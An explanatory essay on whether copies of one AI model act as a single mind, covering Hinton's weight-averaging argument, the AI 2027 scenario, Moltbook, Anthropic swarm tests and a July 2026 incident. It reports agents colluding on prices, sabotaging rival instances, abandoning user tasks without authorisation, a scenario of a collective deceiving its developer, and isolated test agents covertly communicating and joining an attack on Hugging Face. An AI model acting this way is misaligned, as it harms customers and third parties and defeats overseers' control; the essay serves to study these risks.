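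Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, of which 59 were milestones on the way to the theorem. It told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect tasks from the lead, but otherwise left them to organise themselves. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team finished in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered it during the run, but the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time.

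Two months earlier, dozens of agents and one researcher had needed 11 days and, according to Anthropic, about six billion tokens to produce the first such proof. The new team used a third as many tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long. The comparison somewhat favors the new team, which had a better model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

A record of how the work fit together may have mattered as much as the number of agents. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and duplicated work. The agents succeeded after they got a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others. Having identical weights did not keep them informed about one another's progress.

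Adding agents can also make a system worse. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to use fewer agents for many jobs, because a single agent with the right written guides often did better work, faster and more cheaply. Some companies had copied their organisation chart by giving every department its own subagent. The blog claudefa.st notes that dividing up small tasks can cost more than it saves, although on the full BrowseComp test, a Claude Fable 5 orchestrator with cheaper Sonnet 5 workers got 96 percent of the score at 46 percent of the cost.

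Engineers often don't want agents to share all their information. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that the point of subagents is to keep unneeded reasoning out of the orchestrator's working memory. Garg, a software engineer, started to worry about this when results from four subagents working on one program were arriving out of order. The Fermat team wrote about two billion tokens. A million-token context would have held one two-thousandth of that, so an agent that received everything would have had no room to work.

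### What two instances have in common

The answer depends on how developers have connected them. The table compares pairs of instances that run the same model.

| | Two research subagents | Two Fermat helpers | Chats with two different users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Habits and blind spots | Largely the same | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Standing instructions | Mostly the same | Same | Mostly the same |
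| Task | Different parts of one question | Different parts of one proof | Usually unrelated |
| Context | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Notes they can both read | None | A shared database | Normally none |

Developers have invented other ways to connect instances. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes what programmers call "swarms", teams of coding agents that send messages to one another's inboxes.

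Even instances with the same task can get very different results by chance. The single agents in the bug hunt ran the same model on the same code, yet one run could find almost twice as many bugs as another.

### Why one conversation does not teach every copy

A chatbot does not immediately apply what it is told in one conversation to all its others, though people sometimes imagine that it does. If a user in Lisbon tells a chatbot that a certain bridge has closed, it can take this into account for the rest of that conversation. But only the context of that conversation has changed, so a user in Porto who asks about the same bridge a minute later gets an answer that ignores the closure.

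Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for what the chatbot does with the sentence, but *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) argues that the right word is "conditioning", since no weights change. A company may later train a new model on some conversations, but that can take months, and a single remark about a bridge would probably have no noticeable effect.

A shared memory store lets instances share information without changing the weights. If the chatbot saves the closure in a database that every instance can search, the instance in Porto can find it. But that instance has to search for the entry, which then takes up room in its context. The store also spreads mistakes, so a prankster who reports a false closure could mislead every driver who asks. Most chatbots that remember things keep a separate memory for each user, partly for privacy.

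With continual training, a company could update the weights every night with the day's experience, and all instances could start the next morning with new habits and skills. They still would not share a memory of every event, because training stores a particular fact less reliably than a database does. They also would not all change at the same moment. Anthropic's research system introduces new software gradually and runs old and new versions side by side, because some agents are always in the middle of a job. A company introducing new weights would face a similar problem, and for a while it would run two slightly different populations of agents.

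### Hinton's argument about pooled learning

During training, though, copies of a model can share what they learn in a way that people cannot. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers this a decisive advantage of digital minds. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) writes that the strengths of the connections in a person's brain suit only that brain and are lost when the person dies. A teacher can pass on knowledge only by producing words that the student gradually learns to imitate.

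Digital copies can skip the words. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would like to change its weights. The copies then average their changes, and all of them adopt the result:

new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change n) ÷ n

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. One copy, reading chemistry, would raise it by 0.04, and the other, reading French novels, would lower it by 0.02. Both apply the average change, +0.01, so both now have 0.51. After doing this for every weight, each copy has learned something from books only the other read.

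According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, Hinton says a sentence contains only about 100 bits. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. That equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds, day and night.

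The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, since much of what the copies exchange is repetition or noise, and a person who shouts "fire" can convey what matters in very few bits. Still, the copies can pool what they learn in a way that people cannot. No school can give its students the average of what their classmates learned that day. This pooling helps explain how one model comes to know more than any person.

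This exchange happens in training, where thousands of chips process different data and combine the results over very fast connections. It also happens when developers train agents on tasks, since one copy's success can strengthen the same behaviour in all of them. It does not happen in most deployment (the everyday use of a finished model), where the digital minds Hinton describes communicate much as people do, but faster. When an agent in the Fermat team found a useful trick, it had to write it down, and another agent had to read the note.

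Hinton also thinks people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. His argument about weights supports the claim that digital minds could become very capable, but it doesn't establish that the copies would want the same thing.

### The same weights can serve opposite goals

An instance mostly gets its goal from its context. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use Claude to negotiate the price of a used van. One instance tries to lower the price, and the other tries to raise it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave three identical Claude instances contradictory tasks on a shared server. An army whose soldiers all run the same model could therefore fight itself if its units received conflicting orders.

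Because all instances of a model have the same weights, they still share, whatever their tasks, the general tendencies it learned in training, such as politeness, a reluctance to help with crimes or a liking for neat solutions. If training accidentally produced a tendency to avoid being replaced by a newer model, all the instances would share that too. It might not show while they worked on unrelated tasks, and then appear in many of them when the subject of replacement came up.

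Copies may also find it easier to cooperate because each can predict the other. Imagine two instances working for rival firms. Each can share a security fix with the other or keep it secret. If both share, each firm gains 3 points. If both keep quiet, each gains 1. If only one shares, its firm gets nothing and the other firm gets 5. Suppose an instance believes that its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability p. It can then expect

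3p points from sharing, and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p points from secrecy.

Sharing is better if p, the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent. With a stranger, p may be close to 50 percent, and secrecy is better. With a copy in almost the same situation, p might be 95 percent, which makes sharing worth 2.85 points and secrecy 1.2.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One instance's choice doesn't cause the other's, and secrecy earns one or two points more whatever the other does. Different instructions also make the copies less predictable to each other. If they cooperate, the people they work for may not want them to. For example, an agent that reviews code might be lenient with a copy that cheats the same way it would have. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents work well when they can use one another as tools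 but still have trouble treating one another as lasting colleagues. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how much such groups coordinate and conform.

### Training agents to work together

That trouble may be temporary, because developers can train for teamwork directly. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, made this argument and expected teams of agents to become common because they save time and memory. If one agent does five subtasks in a row and each fills 20,000 tokens, it starts the fifth with 80,000 tokens of old material. Five agents can each start with an almost empty context and work at the same time.

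In 2025, developers mostly coordinated such teams by writing detailed instructions. Anthropic's research system had fixed roles for searching and for adding citations, and rules on how many subagents to use. Epoch AI compared these instructions with "let's think step by step", a phrase people once added to questions to get better answers. Training made the phrase unnecessary, and Epoch AI expected the same to happen to hand-written roles. It expected agents to learn by trial and error when to divide a task, how many helpers to start and how to avoid undoing one another's work. Epoch AI acknowledged that customers may not want to pay for the extra tokens, and that some tasks require too much shared context to divide.

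The forecast has held up fairly well. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, is better at delegating to subagents without being told to. The Fermat team also needed only a few sentences about roles. Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents in business also fits, because it is based on the observation that newer models need less structure around them.

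Training agents as a team could make them more like a single agent in an unwelcome way. If a thousand instances receive one score for their joint result, training strengthens whatever raised that score. That might be careful checking, but it might also be a reviewing agent's habit of approving work that looks good to the graders, which is a form of reward hacking that requires more than one agent.

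### The collective in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, presents a modern version of the single machine mind, made up of many copies of one model. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 in September 2027. The copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so a week is like a year to them. They form a corporation inside the company, with managers and departments, and the human staff start to say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean the whole group.

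The copies have more in common than the Fermat team. OpenBrain updates the weights almost continuously. It has trained its models on research problems in which a copy and a thousand others must work together for one score. They also no longer have to think and remember in text. AI 2027 calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

while a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. The fictional models pass such numbers back to themselves as they think and keep them in memory banks, some of which all the agents in a company can use. People can't read them, and even the previous model, Agent-3, can't follow Agent-4's version.

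In this story, training has rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty, so the collective treats rules the way a ruthless business treats regulations. It does its assigned work, avoids attention, and secretly designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The story involves no awakening and no hatred. In one of the two endings, the successor and its Chinese counterpart create a joint AI that serves both, much like the mergers Wei Dai described in the debate over a singleton.

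In a footnote, AI 2027 defends calling the collective "it" on the grounds that the copies are much more alike than the staff of any human organisation and have fewer factions. In its account, no single copy minds being switched off, since this happens all the time in ordinary research and resisting would get in the way. The group, however, tries to survive and expand for the same reasons that companies and government departments do. If that is right, subordinates in a robot army would not each have their own reasons to resist being switched off, which removes one obstacle to the army being unified.

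A good reply is that the scenario assumes most of this unity. A copy that doesn't care about its own survival need not be loyal to the group either, and might tell a supervisor about the plot if asked. According to another footnote, the collective lives through about a decade of its own history in two months, during which ideas can spread and mutate. Human movements with a common founder and scripture have split in less than a decade. Copies with different jobs would also see different evidence about what the group was doing.

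The number of potential informers is a serious problem for any conspiracy. Suppose that each of the 300,000 copies has a chance of just 0.01 percent of reporting the plot. If the copies decide independently, the chance that none reports it is

0.9999^300,000 ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. But if they all decide in the same way because they share the same weights, the chance that none reports it is 99.99 percent. The reply therefore works only if the copies' decisions differ enough, which nobody can infer from the number of copies. People would also have to believe the report. In the story, OpenBrain's own researchers find evidence against Agent-4, and a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

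Other parts of the scenario depend on circumstances. The AI Futures Project warned that its forecast was much less certain after 2026, and in July 2025 it pushed its median estimate for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The scenario also assumed that one company would dominate the American race. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several companies were close together at the start of that year. Rivals would have strong reasons to expose one another's disloyal AIs, unless the AIs found it easier to deal with one another than with people.

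### When a hundred agents make the same mistake

Copies can do harm together without any plot. Suppose each hospital in a group of 100 uses one agent to order medicines. Each day, each agent has a 1 percent chance of getting its order badly wrong. The hospitals can cover for one another only if fewer than ten orders fail that day.

If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is the sum, for k from 10 to 100, of

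C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. The sum comes to about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. The hospitals could expect such a day once in about 36,000 years.

Now suppose all the errors have the same cause. The agents run the same model, which makes errors on a certain date format. On 99 days out of 100, no agent makes a mistake, and on the remaining day all of them do. The chance of ten or more failures is now 1 percent, about 130,000 times as high, and the hospitals can expect a crisis every 100 days. In both cases one agent fails per day on average, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the difference.

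Real groups of agents fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, because a shared weakness causes trouble only in the contexts that trigger it. But even a small shared risk can make a whole group fail at once. If 100 agents each had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and one-tenth of that risk came from a common cause while the rest was independent, all 100 would fail together about once every 1,000 days.

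Having the agents vote doesn't help against such a failure, because they all vote for the same wrong answer. A different company's model might help if it hasn't learned the same mistake from the same websites. The most reliable protection is a check that doesn't depend on a language model. The Fermat team wrote its proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer checked every step regardless of what the thousand agents had in common. The hospitals could use simple software to reject any order ten times larger than usual, though it would miss a normal-sized order for the wrong medicine.

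## Tests of whether groups of AI agents act as one, 2025 to 2026

Sharing the same weights gives agents similar habits but does not guarantee that they can work together as one. Researchers began to measure this in 2025. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of language model agents, using more than 200 tasks. The teams failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of the time, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, which came from badly designed roles, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and poor checking of the finished work.

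In December 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every combination had the same tools and amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. Every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before.

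Some central control limited the damage from mistakes. By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members never compared their work, and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator that checked the members' work. However, the equal budgets put teams at a disadvantage, because members had to divide a fixed number of tokens, while commercial teams often get many more tokens than a single agent would. The models in both studies are also now out of date.

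### Information that only the whole group has

A high score doesn't prove that a group acts as one. Ten agents that search ten libraries separately will find more than a single agent would, even if they never interact. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University therefore tests for synergy, which is information that a group carries but none of its members carries alone. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

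Suppose that two agents, A and B, each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and a box opens only if the colours differ. Somebody who sees one card learns nothing about the box, which still has a 50 percent chance of opening. Somebody who sees both cards knows for certain. In the notation of information theory,

I(A; box) = 0, I(B; box) = 0, I(A, B; box) = 1 bit.

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Here the whole bit is synergy, because only the two cards together provide it.

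Now suppose that B's card is always a copy of A's, and the box opens if they are red. Either card alone gives the full bit, and the second adds nothing to the first. This is redundancy. If instead the box depends only on A's card and B's is unrelated, the bit is unique to A. In general, the information that two agents carry about an outcome has four parts:

I(A, B; outcome) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy.

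Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that perfect copies, or parts that move in perfect synchrony, can supply only redundancy. This fits poorly with the picture of a single machine mind. An army of robots that all knew and did the same things would be very robust, since any survivor could carry on, but its members would have nothing to add to one another. Synergy requires the parts to differ, and it is fragile, as in the first card game, where losing one card destroys all the information.

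### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl looked for synergy among language models using a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. Their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, too high. Agents that reason in the same way can go back and forth like this forever. They could win if five guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6, but nobody can assign those roles.

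Identical habits are a handicap here, and the results of a preliminary round of 7,150 games are consistent with this. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent. Raising the models' "temperature" setting from 0 to 1, which makes their choices more random, increased the odds by about 50 percent.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. The plain instructions were to guess the midpoint of the remaining range and follow the feedback. The second set gave each agent a different personality, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personalities and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and adjust one's own guess to complement theirs.

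Riedl then compared what the agents did in one round with what happened in the next. One of the tests calculates

S = I(group's error now; group's error next) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; group's error next).

If S is above zero, the group's total error predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the agents' separate guesses do. A second test checks every pair of agents for synergy, and a third measures how well any three agents together predict the group's next error. To rule out coincidence, Riedl repeated the calculations on the same games after shuffling the data to break the links between agents or between rounds.

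| Instructions | Groups with significant synergy in pairs | Three agents predict the group's next error | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No | Fewest |
| With personalities | 44% | No | More |
| With personalities and thinking about the others | 18% | Yes | Most |

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group had some synergy, but that only the third became a stable, goal-directed unit. Its agents settled into roles and kept them. All 600 groups used the same weights, so the difference came from a few sentences of instructions. This is good evidence that a model's weights do not determine how united its copies will be.

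There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the third kind of group was a real collective. Groups of this kind had the lowest share of significant results on the pair test, although they were the only kind to pass a stricter version of it. On the test of S, only about 3.5 percent of groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, so the finding depends on combining hundreds of groups. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better, which makes sense because agents in this game need to aim at the same total while guessing different numbers.

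Three other models gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 8B, mostly went back and forth. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do. Riedl warns against reading consciousness into these results, since simple systems can also have synergy, as the two cards do.

### Moltbook and its human authors

In early 2026, many people thought a far larger group of agents was coming alive on Moltbook, an online forum meant only for AI agents that opened on January 28. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the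 most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" means a sudden leap in AI's abilities). Two of the six claims, that machines will awaken and that they will be hostile to humanity, appeared to be coming true in public.

Much of the content on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, came from people. The security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The forum had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could easily post as one. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

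Even posts that a model wrote could originate with a human, because owners chose their agents' personalities and could tell them what to write about. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the forum as "more puppetry than autonomy".

Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted by themselves. Their software woke them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 1 hour and 14.5 hours have the same average but give a score of about 1.5. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3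 percent were in the first group and 54.8 percent in the second, and the rest were unclear.

This method is indirect, because a person can give an agent opinions in advance and let it post them on schedule, and an agent may post irregularly without any help. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that the irregular accounts came back first, as expected if people were operating them. But elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a burst of regular posting by saying that the scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did, which makes the check less convincing.

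The history of particular topics is better evidence. Li traced six that spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The accounts that first posted about consciousness and Crustafarianism did so at irregular times. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account that could not be clearly classified, but such posts fell from 0.43 percent of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06 percent afterwards. Agents wrote about "my human" because the forum's instructions suggested it.

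Moltbook did contain some tight coordination. Four accounts wrote about 32 percent of all comments, almost all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li thinks the four accounts probably had a single human controller who ran them with a script, although the comments were varied enough to leave some doubt.

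The other agents hardly formed relationships. When one commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human social networks.

### What the archive of Moltbook contains

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for roles and teamwork among 90,704 agents in an archive of roughly the forum's first three weeks. They grouped the agents by their place in the network of replies and mentions. The largest group, with 93.5 percent of the agents, hardly took part, and only 77 agents were major hubs. This is far from an army in which every member has a job, though most crowds on the internet are unequal too.

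Yee and Koh also searched 60,045 technical discussions for joint problem solving, meaning discussions with at least three agents and five comments that lasted at least half an hour. They found 164, of which only 11 (6.7 percent) reached their pass mark for quality. Comparable threads with a single agent scored considerably higher.

The comparison may be unfair to the groups, as Yee and Koh acknowledge, because harder problems probably attract longer discussions with more participants. Their score also goes up when a discussion includes code and tests, and it does not measure whether anyone's problem was solved. Still, a population with a common purpose would surely have tried to work together more than 164 times.

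*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites another large analysis, which found that most agents never returned to their own threads and that most comments didn't address the argument they were answering. Meta bought the forum in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the agents' social behaviour.

The forum's weak security was a more realistic danger than its manifestos. Wiz found that outsiders could edit any post, and confirmed this by changing one. Because agents read posts into their contexts, an attacker could have put the same hostile instructions in front of thousands of them. Some would probably have ignored them, but the attacker would have had a kind of central command that the agents had not created themselves.

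### Swarms that hunt for bugs and build games

Laboratory experiments can exclude human authors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes tests in which groups of Claude models worked, traded and quarrelled.

In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had identical instructions and a computer each, and they shared a forum. With a model called Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Part of the swarm's lead came from where it searched, because about half of its discoveries were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

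The swarm organised itself to some extent, with members building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 of the flaws appeared on both lists. Coordination was fairly easy here because the agents didn't depend on one another. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on.

Building a game is harder, since each part has to fit the rest. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It told some swarms only to form teams. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, or a chief executive whose assignments the rest had to accept. The choice made little difference, and putting one agent in charge, as Skynet is in charge of its robots, did not make the swarm work as one. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and people couldn't make sense of the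 controls.

The models differed more in how they worked together. Programmers combine their work through "pull requests", which are proposals to change the shared version. Swarms of 80 agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by hardly touching one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, both shared files and got their changes accepted.

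### The same choice at the same time

The agents had trouble fitting their work together, but they often made identical choices without meaning to. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and each named its own branch, a separate line of work on the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could write about anything, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another swarm to make something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program and then ran into similar problems.

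Shared weights are enough to explain why 18 agents picked the same name, though an observer might suspect a secret agreement. The coincidence was a nuisance to the agents.

When agents compete for something scarce, the result can be much worse than a nuisance. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, but together they blocked the queue, much as Waymo's taxis did with their requests for remote help in San Francisco.

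Similar agents did not reliably cooperate either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which poses the same kind of choice as whether to share a security fix with a copy at a rival firm. Although the agents could talk beforehand, they settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores.

In a market, however, the agents cooperated against the customers. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

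Even without a private channel, the agents matched prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Identical prices alone would not prove collusion, because fierce competition also pushes rivals towards the same price, but under collusion that price stays well above cost. The explicit agreements are clear enough evidence, and they arose among agents with competing goals. Agents can therefore act together against people's interests without being one mind or even sharing the same goals.

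### Four agents and the facts they do not share

One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to directly testing shared memory. It uses a "hidden profile", a kind of task that psychologists introduced in 1985 to study committees (*Consilience*, 2026). In such a task, the facts that every member has favour the wrong choice, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members.

Suppose four agents have to hire either Maria or Tom. All four know that Tom has more experience and interviewed well. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: Tom made up a qualification, his last project failed, Maria rescued a similar project, and her references are excellent. They would easily choose Maria if they shared all of this, but they would hire Tom if they mostly discussed what they all already knew, as human groups often do.

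Anthropic gave groups of four agents such decisions about hiring, investment and property, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. Each decision had two options, so one coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time, whichever model it ran.

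The difference between the last two results measures how far these groups were from being one mind. The single agent had the same weights as the group's members and all the facts they held between them. The group failed because those facts were split across four contexts, and its members either didn't mention the decisive ones or gave way to the majority. Even Mythos 5 did about 15 percentage points worse as four agents than as one.

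*PerspectiveGap* (2026) summarises two other sets of tests, HiddenBench and Silo-Bench, in which agents also did poorly when the facts were spread among them. On Silo-Bench, they often exchanged enough information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. *The Crowd in the Machine* adds that success on its hardest tasks fell to zero with fifty or more agents. Exchanging more messages therefore does not by itself give a group a shared memory it can use.

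Agents that trusted every source would be misled when one lied. Anthropic also tested an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes gave false information. As the false reports became more frequent, the accuracy of some Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Making agents more trusting would help them combine scattered facts but would also make them easier to deceive, so they need to judge which sources to believe on which subjects.

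### Three copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared computer, where only one version could be in use at a time. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to believe that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they sabotaged one another's work.

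Nobody had told the instances to fight. Each was following its own instructions and treated whatever undid its work as an obstacle. They had the same weights but did not side with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AIs will naturally do so.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and the endings varied widely. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one instance winning by force or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the instances worked out that the others had different instructions, apologised in notes, repaired the damage and asked for a person to decide. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

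More capable models did not always reach a truce peacefully. Some instances of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first won by force and only later reversed what they had done. In several runs, Mythos 5 instances settled the dispute peacefully but without authorisation. They held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. One instance looked for a contest that would seem fair but favour its own language.

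### Why similar agents do not make one agent

Distinguishing likeness from unity makes the results easier to understand. Two agents are alike if they tend to do the same thing in the same situation. They are united to the extent that they share information and goals and coordinate their actions. Copies of a model are alike from the start, but to be united they need messages, instructions and some way to settle disagreements.

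Similarity between agents helps when they need to give the same answer and any answer will do. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested whether agents could agree, without negotiating, on which of them should have a goal that several wanted. Across 8,511 conflicts, agents using five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90 percent of the time, and one model reached 99 percent. The other two, both Llama models, reached 70.7 and 60.6 percent. With every model, the teams finished faster on average than under a fixed rule that always gave the same agent priority.

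In the guessing game and the job queue, by contrast, the agents needed to do different things, and their similarity hindered them. Similarity also doesn't help a group use its best member's expertise. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), self-organising teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their expert, even when they knew who the expert was, because they looked for a compromise between everyone's views. Larger teams did worse. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead, so a team that learned to follow its expert might become easier to hijack.

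*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models to the computer networks that engineers have studied since the 1980s. Both face delays, conflicting versions and failed members. On this view, more capable models may handle these problems better but will not eliminate them.

Newer models already coordinate better on some measures. They combine more of their code, make better use of scattered facts and make peace more often. But the improvement is uneven. Mythos Preview, for example, was reluctant to share files. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from good behaviour by each agent. The tests are also biased towards similar agents, because most of them used copies of one Claude model with nearly the same instructions. Agents from different companies would have less in common.

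The task may matter as much as the model. *The Crowd in the Machine* contrasts the agents on Moltbook, which had no particular shared goal, with the agents of July 2026, which had a hard task, a restriction in their way and a real stake in the result, and got further together than any could have alone.

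## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents formed a group without being asked to. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers gave agents a forum or a shared computer and watched what they did with it, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a cybersecurity test alone, each in its own isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and divided up work among themselves. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

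Most of what outsiders know about how the agents organised comes from two accounts published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on work it did with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators could read the agents' "chains of thought", the notes a model writes to itself before it acts. These notes are the main evidence for what the agents believed and intended, but may not reveal everything that drove the agents' behaviour.

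### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get a "flag", a piece of hidden text that proves it broke in. OpenAI uses the test to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' agents have. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

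About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent had a budget that limited how much it could think and do before its run ended, and some budgets were large enough for a run to last days.

The agents had no approved way to contact one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where one agent could leave traces that others could see. OpenAI's technical report dates the first deliberate note to May 12. During a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a request in the store. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

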